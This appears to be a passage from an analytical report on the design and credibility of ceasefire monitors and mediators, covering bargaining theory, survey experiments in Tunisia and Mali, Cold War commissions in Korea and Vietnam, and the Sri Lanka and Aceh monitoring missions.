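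A monitor reports whether the parties have kept their word, which helps each side decide whether to trust the other enough to go on cooperating. The danger is that a monitor who wants only to keep the ceasefire alive will overlook violations. Even a strictly neutral observer can do this if its sponsors treat every reported violation as a setback.

Indifference between the sides doesn't by itself make a third party less credible. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) notes that, in a simple bargaining model, an informed mediator with no preference about who wins or whether war breaks out can credibly tell the truth because it has nothing to gain by lying. A monitor comes closer to this position if its staff and sponsors care more about accurate reports than about a clean record for the ceasefire.

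Kydd's earlier model still implies that a monitor's report carries more weight when it goes against the monitor's sympathies. The Bayesian calculation from the first section can show how much more. Suppose again that a party sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and that each monitor detects 80% of violations. A monitor friendly to the rival hides half of the violations it detects and raises false alarms in only 0.5% of innocent cases. A monitor hostile to the rival hides nothing but raises false alarms in 30% of innocent cases. A neutral monitor hides nothing and raises false alarms in 2%.

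| Monitor | Belief that the rival cheated, after an accusation | Belief that the rival cheated, after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's friend | 95% | 13% |
| Neutral | 91% | 5% |
| The rival's enemy | 40% | 7% |

Accusations are most convincing when they come from a monitor friendly to the rival, but that monitor's clean reports are the least reassuring. Clean reports from a monitor hostile to the rival are nearly as good as a neutral monitor's, though its accusations are weak evidence. A party that can appoint only one monitor should generally prefer a neutral one, because it can't know in advance whether it will need to believe an accusation or a clean report.

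Both of Kydd's models concern claims made without evidence, but monitors can often provide evidence. A photograph of a tank in a demilitarised zone is persuasive whoever took it, as long as others can confirm the place and date. The monitor's motives matter more when it has to interpret ambiguous evidence, or when nobody else can tell what it left out.

### Mediators who know only what the parties tell them

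Kydd assumes that mediators have some information of their own. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator that has to get all its information from the parties can't achieve anything the parties couldn't achieve by talking directly.

In one example, two countries are bargaining over something worth 1. Country 1 would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Country 2's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1 can demand *p* + 0.1, which Country 2 will always accept, or *p* + 0.5, which Country 2 will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand has an average payoff of *p* + 0.2, which is more than *p* + 0.1, so Country 1 chooses it and takes a 50% risk of war.

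Suppose a mediator asks Country 2 about its costs. If the mediator would pass on the answer and Country 1 would believe it, a high-cost Country 2 gains 0.4 by claiming that its costs are low. Country 2 therefore says its costs are low whether or not they are, and the mediator learns nothing. If Country 1 wouldn't believe the mediator, Country 2 has no reason to lie, but its honest answer doesn't help. Changing the mediator's bias only changes whether communication fails between Country 2 and the mediator or between the mediator and Country 1.

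Fey and Ramsay prove this for any bargaining procedure in which the parties are uncertain about each other's costs of war and each can reject a settlement and fight. The mediator may have any preferences and may carry private messages between the parties as often as it likes, but it may not make threats, offer rewards or change the rules of the bargaining.

Go-betweens can still be useful if the theorem is right. Countries without embassies in each other's capitals may be unable to talk directly, and leaders may need cover for talks their voters would oppose, as the Israeli government did before the Oslo accords with the Palestinians. The theorem also concerns facts that only the parties can know, such as how much a leader is willing to sacrifice, but outsiders can investigate other facts, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory or who would probably win a war. During a crisis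 between India and Pakistan in 1990, the US envoy Robert Gates brought both governments American intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would gain from fighting.

Fey and Ramsay explicitly leave room for institutions that monitor behaviour the other side can't otherwise observe. A monitor can count guns itself instead of asking a general how many there are. It loses much of this advantage if it depends on the parties' own incident reports or visits only places its hosts have chosen, because hosts with an incentive to mislead their rival then have an incentive to mislead the monitor too.

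### What the tests found

The statistical evidence that mediators' information matters is stronger than the evidence that their bias does. Burcu Savun's 2008 study used a mediator's diplomatic missions in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its military alliances to measure how much it was likely to know. The study first estimated whether mediation would occur and then whether it would succeed. Fey and Ramsay report that the predicted chance of success was 1.4% for a mediator with no such information, 6% with a low level, 18.2% with a medium level and 39.7% with a high level.

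These are large differences, but embassies, trade and alliances give a mediator more than information. A major trading partner can threaten to stop buying, and an ally has a stake in the outcome. Some of what Savun attributes to knowledge may therefore come from influence or from bias itself. In *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels focus instead on what individual diplomats know, and argue that experienced diplomats who know the country, the combatants and civil society mediate more effectively.

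Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. They separated third parties who acted as go-betweens before any fact-finding from those who arbitrated or brought about negotiations. Arbitrating or bringing about negotiations roughly doubled the odds that a dispute would end. Acting as a go-between raised the odds by about half, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

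That is weaker support than it sounds. Within the margin of error, go-betweens could do anything from cutting the odds by about 40% to more than tripling them, so the data can't show that they have no effect, or even that they do worse than arbitrators. Fey and Ramsay also call their measure crude, because some of their go-betweens may have had private information.

They also cite an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students negotiated a simulated border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the students' results and shortened the crisis. Mediators who could only pass messages and discuss options may have lowered the average payoff. But the students reached agreement more often with either kind of mediator than without one, which suggests that talking through a third party can help in ways the theorem leaves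 out.

Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which state leaders mediated. Challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator, which is consistent with the idea that friends are better at persuading a party to concede. But Kydd acknowledges that many of these mediators were great powers that could have pressured their allies instead of informing them.

A third party with ties to both sides may do better than one with ties to neither. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, found that organisations whose members supported both sides outperformed those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. Such an organisation might have members who can speak to each party as a friend. It might also have more money and influence to use on them, and the study found that trade leverage also increased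 the chance of success.

Crescenzi and colleagues used territorial, maritime and river disputes in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001 to test whether mediators are more useful when their lies are more likely to be exposed. They expected democracies to be more honest mediators because a free press might catch them lying. In 1852, for example, the *New York Times* published the full instructions of a US envoy who was mediating between Haiti and St. Domingo, including when he should threaten a blockade. They also expected mediators to be more honest when more of the world was democratic and when the disputing states belonged to more of the same international organisations.

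All three factors were associated with more frequent and more successful mediation. But the effects on success depended on the parties' decision to use mediation, and Crescenzi and colleagues infer that parties and mediators tend to choose it when it is likely to work. The results also come from one region, where the United States was a democracy and by far the strongest power for much of the period. The study measures the conditions that should discourage lying, so it can't show directly that democratic mediators lied less.

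## Choosing the nationality and make-up of the team

Parties that agree on an outside monitor still have to decide whose officers will do the job. They can invite states with no stake in the dispute, appoint a panel balanced between each side's friends, or send mixed teams that include their own officers.

Monitors from states with no stake in the dispute offer the best chance of a single set of reports that both sides can use. They have no ally to protect, so they can reach findings quickly. But they often know little about the country, and their state may acquire a stake later.

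A balanced panel gives each side at least one member it trusts. A party will struggle to dismiss a finding that its trusted member endorses, but that member can also refuse to endorse any findings.

A mixed team includes an officer from each party and usually an outsider. The officers know the terrain and can talk their way through their own side's checkpoints, but they also answer to commanders who may not want the truth reported.

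Organisers can combine these approaches, as they did in Aceh in 2005 with monitors from both the European Union and ASEAN. Experiments in Tunisia and Mali give some idea of how much a monitor's nationality matters to the people the monitor is trying to convince.

### Which observers Tunisians believed

Tunisia elected a president in a runoff in December 2014, nearly four years after a revolution removed its dictator. Observers came from many countries and organisations, and all the main groups judged the election broadly sound. In *Who's There?*, Bush and Prather (2018) used this election to test whether it mattered who the observers were.

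In the two weeks after the vote, local interviewers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,107 adults. They rolled dice to decide what each person would hear. One group heard nothing about observers. The others heard that observers had watched the voting and counting, in wording that differed only in whether the observers came from the United States, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisia. The interviewers then asked whether people trusted the results and whether they thought the results reflected the will of the people.

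On average, hearing about observers did not change people's confidence in the election. Only hearing about Arab League observers raised it, increasing the odds of a more trusting answer by about 65%. In the group that heard nothing about observers, 75% of people answered yes to both questions, and the same increase in odds would raise that to roughly 83%.

The evidence that the Arab League had an effect, compared with the group that heard nothing, is slightly weaker than researchers usually require. If it had no real effect, a difference this large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, and the usual limit is 5%. The evidence for the Arab League's lead over the African Union and the American observers was stronger, since differences that large would appear by chance 0.4% and 1.9% of the time, respectively.

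Tunisians were more likely to consider observers both capable of detecting fraud and free of party bias if they came from the Arab League than if they came from the United States, the African Union or Tunisia itself. European Union observers came close on this combined measure. Specialists would not have predicted the League's lead, because few of its members are democracies and it typically sends small teams for a few days without a standard method. Bush and Prather suggest that Tunisians credited the League with money and local knowledge. Its members had also backed different sides in the region's politics. Saudi Arabia supported secularists and Qatar supported Islamists, while Kuwait and Oman stayed out. The League therefore resembled a balanced panel more than a group of states with no stake.

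Popularity doesn't explain the result. In an earlier round of the survey, 80% of Tunisians viewed the European Union favourably, but only 63% viewed Arab states favourably. Familiarity doesn't explain it either, since people rated the Tunisian observers among the more biased and didn't think them especially capable.

The effect was concentrated among people who had not supported the winner, Beji Caid Essebsi. His supporters already trusted the election, so their trust had little room to rise. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a monitor, because the losing side is the one that must be persuaded to accept the result.

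Bush and Prather found that people's views of whether the observers were capable and unbiased accounted for about 40% of the Arab League's advantage over the other groups. That estimate is only a correlation, because researchers can assign people a description of an observer but not an opinion of it. Bush and Prather (2022) report in a later book chapter, *Intervener Identity*, that capable and unbiased monitors also increased confidence in elections in the United States. In Georgia they found this only among part of the public.

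The Tunisian experiment tested only reassuring statements. Nobody heard the Arab League call the election a fraud, so the results can't show whether people would have believed that accusation from its observers. A companion experiment after Tunisia's parliamentary election did compare observers' positive and negative statements. Bush and Prather, in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, found that the difference in people's confidence was statistically significant but small.

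### UN and French peacekeepers in Mali

The political scientist William Nomikos ran two experiments in Mali, where the Tuareg, a minority concentrated in the north, have repeatedly rebelled against the government. UN and French troops arrived in 2013. Many other Malians think France favours the Tuareg, partly because French colonial administrators gave Tuareg chiefs a good deal of autonomy.

*Individual Peace*, a chapter of Nomikos's book on Mali, describes a game that 512 non-Tuareg residents of Bamako, the capital, played in early 2016. Each player received 1,000 West African francs, about a day's wage, and chose how much to send to a partner. The staff showed each player a photograph of the partner, a Tuareg man, and doubled whatever the player sent. The partner could then return some of the money or keep it all. The players thought they were playing with a real person, but Nomikos had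 programmed the partner's behaviour.

One group played without outside enforcement. Players in another group learned that two UN peacekeepers elsewhere in the building would fine anyone 500 francs for sending too little. A third group heard the same about two French peacekeepers.

The other experiment was a survey of 874 people in Bamako and 12 villages in central Mali. *Do UN Peacekeepers Reduce Communal Violence?* (Nomikos, 2020) describes it in detail. Everyone heard about two families disputing land and cattle, with one family threatening to use guns. Some also heard that two UN peacekeepers had discovered the dispute, and others that two French peacekeepers had. The interviewers then asked how likely violence was.

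| | No outsider | French | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent to the Tuareg partner, out of 1,000 francs | 601 | 631 | 797 |
| Share of people who thought violence likely | 42% | 39% | 19% |

The UN made a large difference in both experiments, while the results with the French were statistically indistinguishable from those with no outsider. Players also expected their Tuareg partner to return more under UN enforcement (556 francs on average) than under French enforcement (452).

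Nomikos attributes the gap to perceived impartiality. In the villages, nearly 80% of people said that the UN favoured no ethnic group, compared with fewer than 40% for France. But in his own analysis of the survey, perceived impartiality accounts for only about a quarter of the UN's advantage. Other differences between the two forces must explain the rest, and the experiment doesn't identify them.

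The peacekeepers in the game could also punish people, which most monitors can't do. And no player belonged to the Tuareg minority, so the game shows only which enforcer one side trusted. A monitor has to convince both sides, and the Tuareg might have ranked the two forces differently.

In an earlier draft, *Perceptions of Bias and Local-Level Peacekeeping*, Nomikos (2019) claims that UN peacekeepers also outperformed Mali's own security forces. Neither experiment tested this, because neither included a Malian enforcer. The Malian police appear only in a survey question, where about 69% of villagers agreed that the police knew about their village's problems, compared with 14% for France and 13% for the UN. The UN evidently didn't need a reputation for local knowledge to be trusted, which differs from what Bush and Prather suspect about the Arab League in Tunisia.

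Nationality may matter within a single mission too. *Communal Peace*, the next chapter of the book, compares UN troops from Togo and Senegal in Mopti, a region of central Mali. The Fulani, an important minority there, have political influence in Senegal but not in Togo, so Nomikos expected other groups to suspect the Senegalese of bias. An increase from zero to 500 Togolese troops was associated with a fall in the monthly chance of communal violence from 14% to 2%. A similar increase in Senegalese troops was associated with no significant change.

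This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiments because the UN didn't assign troops at random. It sent a large Togolese contingent to Douentza in 2014 and built up the Senegalese force in the town of Mopti from 2017, so the effect of nationality is hard to separate from the effects of place and time. In the northern region of Kidal, where the Fulani matter less, Nomikos found no consistent pattern for either country's troops.

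### From citizens to commanders

These studies looked at ordinary citizens, but it is mostly commanders and ministers who decide whether to keep a ceasefire. Citizens who know little about a monitor may judge it by the country that sent it. Generals have scouts, intercepted messages and perhaps years of dealings with the monitor's officers, so the monitor's nationality should matter less to them and its record more. They are also more likely than Tunisian voters to know that a mission is small and poorly equipped.

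Governments and armed groups also have reasons to reject reports they privately believe. *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on election observers, describes how governments accused of misconduct question the observers' motives and cite more favourable verdicts from friendly organisations. A survey that measures belief can't predict whether a party will publicly reject a report. The participants in the Tunisian and Malian experiments also didn't hear politicians denounce the observers, as people in a real dispute probably would.

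Nomikos makes a similar distinction in reply to some scholars who argue that the UN Security Council's biases make UN peacekeepers look partial. He says this concerns political elites and armed groups more than citizens quarrelling over land. If he is right, his finding that citizens trust the UN is weak evidence about whether rebel leaders do.

Citizens' views still matter, because leaders get political cover only from a monitor their public respects, and monitors on the ground depend on villagers to tell them what happened. Surveys of this kind are therefore useful for ruling out nationalities that the public would reject. Organisers have to ask the commanders themselves whom they would accept, and the answers may be tactical.

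### Balanced panels in Korea and Vietnam

There were three well-known attempts during the Cold War to balance a panel between each side's friends. The first was the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea. The Geneva agreement of 1954, which ended France's war in Vietnam, set up a commission of three states. The Paris agreement of 1973, under which American troops left Vietnam, replaced it with a commission of four.

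| Commission | Closer to the Western-backed side | Closer to the communist side | In between | What could block a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | Sweden, Switzerland | Poland, Czechoslovakia | None | A two–two split |
| Vietnam, 1954 | Canada | Poland | India (chair) | Any two members, or any one on the gravest violations |
| Vietnam, 1973 | Canada, Indonesia (formally non-aligned) | Hungary, Poland | None | Any one member |

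In Korea, the commission split two against two when the Polish and Czechoslovak members opposed inspections in the North that the Swedish and Swiss members wanted. The Swedes and Swiss complained that they saw little in the North beyond what their hosts chose to declare. The UN Command, which led the forces defending South Korea, believed the inspections restrained its own side while the North brought in aircraft unobserved.

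The South Korean government regarded the Poles and Czechoslovaks as spies. In August 1955 crowds protested outside the inspectors' quarters, and American soldiers had to hold them back. The following summer the UN Command made the inspection teams leave the South, and the teams in the North withdrew as well. A year later the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the armistice's limits on new weapons. The commission survived at Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies, but without its inspection teams it could no longer do its main job.

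When communist rule ended in Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1989, North Korea lost its friends on the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. After Czechoslovakia split in two in 1993, North Korea refused to let the Czech Republic inherit the seat, and the Czech delegation left. North Korea forced the Polish delegation out in 1995. Swedish and Swiss officers still live at Panmunjom, and Polish delegates visit through South Korea. North Korea ignores the commission, which it now sees as made up entirely of the other side's friends.

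India could break ties on the three-member commission in Vietnam by siding with either Canada or Poland. In 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was supporting armed attacks in the South. They also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting American military aid. Poland dissented from the finding against the North. In February 1965 India and Poland issued a message about American air raids on North Vietnam, and Canada attached its own statement blaming the North's aggression.

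The commission could therefore produce findings, but they depended on one government, whose foreign policy mattered greatly to both sides. In 1972 India raised its diplomatic relations with North Vietnam to embassy level. South Vietnam responded by refusing the new Indian chairman a visa, and the commission had to move its headquarters from Saigon to Hanoi, the capital of one of the parties it was supposed to supervise.

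The negotiators in 1973 went back to four members and required unanimity. Hungary and Poland would not endorse findings against the communist side, and many complaints ended without an agreed report or even an investigation. Canada, which had joined reluctantly and promised to speak publicly about what it saw, withdrew at the end of July 1973, after about six months. Iran replaced it, which kept the numbers even but left each member's veto intact. The commission lasted until North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

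A veto does most harm to the credibility of reports that find no violation. Suppose again that a party sees a 20% chance that its rival has cheated, and that a panel detects 80% of violations. If the rival's friends block nine out of ten of the panel's findings, only 16 in 1,000 cases end in an accusation. Those 16 accusations would be very convincing, but in the other 984 cases the party's suspicion would fall only from 20% to just under 19%.

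Adding a tiebreaker solves this problem only if both sides continue to accept the tiebreaker. Instead, when the panel can't agree, each member can publish what it saw, as members did in minority statements in Vietnam. Readers then get the evidence but have to decide which member to believe.

### Teams that include the parties' own officers

Korea also had mixed teams, which investigated incidents in the demilitarised zone for the armistice's joint commission rather than for the neutral states. The UN Command supplied half the officers on each team, and the North Korean and Chinese side supplied the other half. When the officers disagreed, there was no outsider to decide, and the matter went up to the joint commission, which was split in the same way. North Korea stopped taking part in joint investigations in the late 1960s.

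A ceasefire in Sudan's Nuba Mountains had better results with outsiders on the monitoring team. In January 2002 the government and the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Movement agreed to a Joint Military Commission under a Norwegian general. Officers from both sides patrolled with unarmed international monitors and tried to settle complaints on the spot by consensus. The ceasefire held until the two sides signed a national peace agreement in January 2005.

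The mixed teams probably helped, since an officer who has visited a site with his enemy can explain to his own commander what they found. But both sides were also making progress in the national talks, so they had reasons to behave well whoever was monitoring them. The Nuba case shows that enemies who want a ceasefire can patrol together, but it doesn't show whether joint patrols would make them want one.

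The parties can get some of the same benefit from civilians. PILPG's *Civilians and Civil Society Support to Ceasefires* notes that a party will find it harder to dismiss reports by a civilian group connected to it. But the other party has to accept a group it expects to be biased. Having one such group from each side would make that easier, but would create another possible deadlock.

Under Sri Lanka's 2002 ceasefire, each of six districts had a five-member monitoring body. The government appointed two members, the Tamil Tigers appointed two, and an international monitor chaired it. The parties could nominate retired judges, religious leaders and other prominent citizens instead of soldiers. Local people could take complaints to these bodies, but a Nordic mission was the main monitor.

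### How the Nordic mission in Sri Lanka lost most of its monitors

The Tamil Tigers had been fighting since the 1980s for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. Norway brokered the ceasefire that the Tigers and the government signed in February 2002. The agreement established the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, made up of unarmed civilians from Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland. None of these countries had colonized Sri Lanka or had an obvious interest in who won.

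From the beginning, Norway both mediated the peace talks and appointed the head of the monitoring mission, who had the final say on what the ceasefire agreement meant. A harsh ruling against either side could therefore damage Norway's negotiations. Each side could also treat any disappointment with the mediator as evidence against the monitors.

In October 2003, Sri Lanka's president, Chandrika Kumaratunga, accused Tryggve Tellefsen, the Norwegian head of the ceasefire monitoring mission, of alerting the Tamil Tigers to a naval operation against them. She demanded his removal, and Norway replaced him. Many Sinhalese nationalists considered the Norwegians friends of the Tigers, but the mission's published rulings don't fit that view well. By April 2007 it had held the Tigers responsible for more than 3,800 violations and the government for about 350. These totals can't prove that the monitors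 were impartial, since nobody knows how many violations each side committed, but a mission intent on protecting the Tigers would have been very unlikely to publish them.

The ceasefire was already failing when the European Union put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations at the end of May 2006. Of the five countries that supplied monitors, Sweden, Denmark and Finland belonged to the EU, while Norway and Iceland did not. The Tigers argued that citizens of countries that called them terrorists could not be neutral, and they demanded that all monitors from the three EU states leave by 1 September.

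The monitors had no part in the EU's decision, and their conduct had not changed. But the mission had to comply because it needed the Tigers' consent to work in the areas they controlled. It had 57 monitors, and removing the 37 from EU states left 20. Norway and Iceland sent more people, but the mission only grew back to about 30.

The departures also worsened the original problem with Norway's role. Ulf Henricsson, who headed the mission in the summer of 2006, was a Swede, so he had to leave too, and a Norwegian, Lars Johan Sølvberg, succeeded him. Norway was again both mediator and head of the mission, and Iceland was the only other contributor.

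The Tigers may have sincerely doubted the EU monitors, or they may have wanted to punish the EU and be watched less closely. Either way, the mission had to prepare to lose most of its staff just as major fighting resumed in July and August. The fighting continued through 2007. The government withdrew from the ceasefire in January 2008, and the mission closed. The war ended in May 2009 with the defeat of the Tigers.

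The EU's decision shrank the mission, but a full-strength mission would probably not have prevented the return to war. *When the Going Gets Tough…* (2015), based on a survey and in-depth interviews of the monitors, concludes that the mission depended on the goodwill of the parties. It could strengthen the peace while relations were improving, but lost most of its potential to do so once they deteriorated and the conflict escalated.

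The organisers might have limited the damage by considering which blocs the monitors' countries belonged to. Nearly two-thirds of the mission's staff in 2006 came from states bound by the same EU decisions on terrorism and sanctions, although the mission looked diverse because it drew on five Nordic countries. If EU states had supplied only a third of the 57 monitors, the same demand would have removed 19 people instead of 37. Recruiting from more blocs has a drawback, because officers from countries with similar training and languages work together more easily.

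## Agreeing the mandate, the pay and the staff

After choosing a monitor, the parties have to write down what it may do. Potter traces many of the worst problems that ceasefire monitors face to gaps and vague wording in the original agreement, rather than to the monitors' own mistakes. The parties then have to fill those gaps in public, often after one of them has already been accused.

The parties need to settle what counts as a violation, where the monitors can go, who rules on disputes and who receives the reports. They also need to decide how long the mission stays, who can end it, who pays and who employs the staff. The documents that set up the Aceh Monitoring Mission of 2005–2006 covered nearly all of these points.

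The Free Aceh Movement (GAM), a separatist group, formed in 1976 in Aceh, an Indonesian province on Sumatra. *The EU mission in Aceh* (Braud and Grevi, 2005) puts the number of deaths in the conflict at 10,000. The Indian Ocean tsunami devastated the province in December 2004, and Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, then brokered a settlement in just over six months. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2008), GAM accepted more autonomy within Indonesia, while the government made concessions on local political parties and security. The two sides signed the settlement in Helsinki on 15 August 2005 and asked the European Union and ASEAN countries to monitor it.

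### Defining a violation

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Government of Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) set numbers for the main military promises. GAM would disband 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons. The government would withdraw the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside, leaving 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in Aceh. Disarmament and withdrawal would both begin on 15 September and finish by 31 December. The army also had to notify the head of the mission before moving any unit larger than a platoon.

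Precise numerical targets protect a monitor's independence, because counting takes less judgement than deciding whether a party has acted in good faith. But a party can meet a target without doing everything it promised. GAM promised to give up all its weapons, and a count of 840 surrendered weapons could not show whether it had kept others.

The agreement also didn't define what counted as a weapon. GAM handed in 1,011 weapons, but only 840 counted towards the total, according to *Disarmament*, part of the Peace Accords Matrix, a database on how parties carry out peace agreements. The mission destroyed the 840 immediately and in public, according to BICC, a German peace research institute.

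Human rights were harder to measure. The government promised to follow two UN covenants, and the mission had to "monitor the human rights situation", but the agreement set no benchmarks. Potter identifies human rights as a common gap in ceasefire agreements. She suggests classifying violations in advance, so that monitors know which to raise publicly and which to handle in other ways. Many alleged violations turn out to be ordinary crimes such as cattle theft, and a mission that has to investigate them all will have less time for serious violations.

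### Exchanging weapons for troop withdrawals

The disarmament and the withdrawal each had four stages. At each stage GAM disarmed first, and the government withdrew some of its forces as soon as the mission had verified the disarmament. GAM therefore never had to give up all its weapons before seeing whether the government would withdraw.

To use invented numbers, suppose the government values the completed deal at 10 but would gain 16 by collecting all of GAM's weapons and leaving its own troops in place. If the deal required GAM to hand over all its weapons and the government to withdraw all its troops at once, the government would cheat unless it would then lose something else worth more than 6, such as foreign aid.

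Now divide the exchange into four equal stages. The government can gain only 4 by cheating at any one stage, and it would forfeit the rest of the deal, which is worth 10 at the first stage and 2.5 at the last. Cheating is most tempting at the last stage, but an outside loss of more than 1.5 is enough to prevent it. In general, if cheating on the whole deal is worth *G*, completing it is worth *V* and there are *n* equal stages, the outside loss must exceed

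(*G* − *V*) / *n*

Stages reduce the need for outside pressure but don't remove it. If GAM expected the government to cheat at the end, it would keep its last weapons. The third stage would then become the last, and the same reasoning, repeated for each earlier stage, would undo the whole exchange. In Aceh, both parties had something to lose outside the exchange. They declared in the agreement that rebuilding after the tsunami could succeed only if they settled the conflict peacefully.

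This arrangement puts pressure on the monitor. The government didn't have to withdraw its troops until the mission had verified GAM's weapons, so a dispute over the count could have halted the process.

### Movement, rulings and reports

Monitors are most independent when they can go anywhere without permission. The agreement gave them unrestricted movement in Aceh and denied both parties a veto over their operations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/765/CFSP* (2005) approved letters between Indonesia and the EU that set out more detailed terms. The letters made movement subject to Indonesian laws on areas closed for national security. Their wording leaves unclear whether this exception applied inside Aceh, where the monitors had to check on troops, or only in the rest of Indonesia.

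The letters also promised the mission access to government buildings and documents it needed for its mandate. Any dispute over these terms had to go through diplomatic channels, so the head of the mission couldn't order the government to grant access.

The monitors were unarmed, and the Indonesian government was responsible for their safety. In exceptional cases, the head of the mission could send out a patrol without a government escort, but the government then took no responsibility for its security. Villagers may speak more freely when no police are listening, so going without an escort could get the monitors better information but put them in more danger.

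The head of the mission, Pieter Feith of the EU, had unusually strong powers to settle disputes. The Government of Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement agreed that he would first discuss a dispute with them and then make a binding ruling. If that didn't work, he would meet a senior representative of each side and rule again. He also decided disputed amnesty cases, with advice from the mission's lawyer.

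In Aceh, disputes that the head of the monitoring mission failed to resolve went to Ahtisaari, the mediator, for a final decision. He was chairman of the Crisis Management Initiative (CMI), the Finnish organisation that had facilitated the talks. Norway also had a role in both mediation and monitoring in Sri Lanka, but it appointed the head of the monitoring mission there, whereas Ahtisaari would rule only on unresolved disputes.

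Giving one outsider the power to decide avoids the vetoes that paralysed the four-member commission in Vietnam, but it can weaken the parties' sense of responsibility. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Third-party Support for Ceasefire Mediation in Ukraine* (2026) warns that Russia and Ukraine could leave their own duties to a strong supervisory board and then blame it for failures. They might also reject such a board as too intrusive. They might more readily accept a small team of experts who give discreet technical advice on request, but that advice wouldn't bind them.

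The force of a binding ruling depends on the consequences of ignoring it. The Aceh agreement set no penalty for a party that defied the head of the mission, although individual GAM members who used weapons after the signing lost their right to amnesty.

The head of the mission reported regularly to both parties and to designated offices in the EU and the ASEAN countries that supplied monitors. The letters also gave him free access to the media, protected the mission's files and exempted its staff from arrest. A monitor that can report to outsiders without the parties' approval is harder to silence, but a party that fears publicity may show the monitor less.

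### How long the mission stays

A mission is most secure if its term outlasts the last promise it has to monitor. The letters set an end date for the Aceh mission of 15 March 2006, six months after it began, unless Indonesia and the EU agreed to extend it. But one of the mission's tasks was to monitor changes to the law, and the deadline for the new law on governing Aceh was 31 March. The mission couldn't finish its work unless Indonesia consented to an extension, which gave the government potential leverage over it.

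GAM had no formal say because it was not a party to the letters, but both sides wanted the mission to stay. Indonesia requested the final extension with GAM's full support, according to Agence Europe (2006). The mission closed on 15 December 2006.

A short term may also make foreign monitors more acceptable to a government, which knows when they will leave. Sponsors can avoid paying for a mission that no longer has a purpose. One compromise would be to end the mission when particular tasks are complete, although a party could then prolong it by delaying those tasks.

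Under the letters, neither Indonesia nor the EU could end the mission early without the other's agreement. This gave the monitors formal protection, but they still depended on Indonesian forces for their security.

### The mission's money and staff

Neither Indonesia nor GAM paid the monitors. The money came from EU member states and the EU's foreign policy budget, according to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation. Indonesia contributed mainly in kind, by providing security and agreeing to lend the mission government-owned premises free of charge where available.

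Outside funding prevents a party from punishing an unwelcome report by withholding the monitors' pay, but leaves the mission dependent on its sponsors. Potter advises against relying on voluntary contributions. The EU had to improvise to find money for the Aceh mission in time, and Braud and Grevi warned that it couldn't keep launching missions this way. The amounts were modest by the end, when the Council of the European Union (2006) budgeted €1.53 million for the additional costs of the mission's last three months.

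Most of the monitors were on secondment, so they worked for the mission but remained employees of their home governments. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/495/CFSP* (2005) lists the ASEAN contributors as Brunei, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. Indonesia, itself a member of ASEAN, had invited them, which could have made GAM suspicious. But the EU and ASEAN monitors worked under a single head, and neither bloc could veto his rulings.

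A monitor on secondment may hesitate to report something that would embarrass the government that controls their career. The problem is worse for weapons inspectors whose home intelligence services want their findings. In Aceh, the home governments also kept the power to discipline their monitors and to waive their immunity. Employing staff directly would protect them better, but the mission would have to recruit and pay them itself. Potter finds that missions usually start late because of cumbersome rules on recruitment and funding, not because money or people are unavailable. The Aceh mission began work a month after the parties signed the agreement, which would have been difficult with newly recruited staff.

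### How much the design mattered in Aceh

The mission started with only about 80 monitors. By the end of 2005, it had reported that the disarmament and troop withdrawal were complete, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*.

Most accounts credit the parties with much of the mission's success. Schulze, in *Mission Not So Impossible*, lists five reasons for it, putting the commitment of GAM and Indonesia first and the mission's leadership and impartiality second. The other three are support from EU member states, a quick amnesty and the Commission on Security Arrangements, where the mission met both parties to discuss security problems.

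The parties had begun to move towards peace before the monitors arrived. According to the United States Institute of Peace, they were in contact even before the tsunami, which then strengthened their will to settle. Braud and Grevi also emphasise the changing balance of power in Jakarta and the conciliatory approach of the new president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono. CMI (2012) attributes the agreement to the parties' willingness to set aside their differences.

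An earlier truce in Aceh also had international monitors, but it collapsed in May 2003. According to an account reproduced on the Tamil Nation website, GAM refused to drop its demand for independence, and the army encouraged demonstrations against the monitors while preparing a new offensive. The government issued an ultimatum, GAM rejected it, and the war resumed.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the later mission's design, because the president, the political terms and the level of foreign attention had also changed. But if this account is right, the earlier truce failed over independence, which better monitoring rules could not have resolved. Sri Lanka is another reason for caution, because the head of the mission there also had the final say on what the ceasefire agreement meant, and the country still returned to war.

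Braud and Grevi argue that in Aceh, GAM and the government distrusted each other too much to carry out their agreement without effective monitoring. The staged exchange and a single person to settle disputes probably helped them proceed despite this distrust. But the two sides' commitment to peace was probably the larger cause of success, so mediators who copy these clauses for less willing parties shouldn't expect the same result.

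### The Gujarat experiment on auditors' pay

One successful mission can't show how much any single clause contributed. The evidence about pay is much stronger and comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

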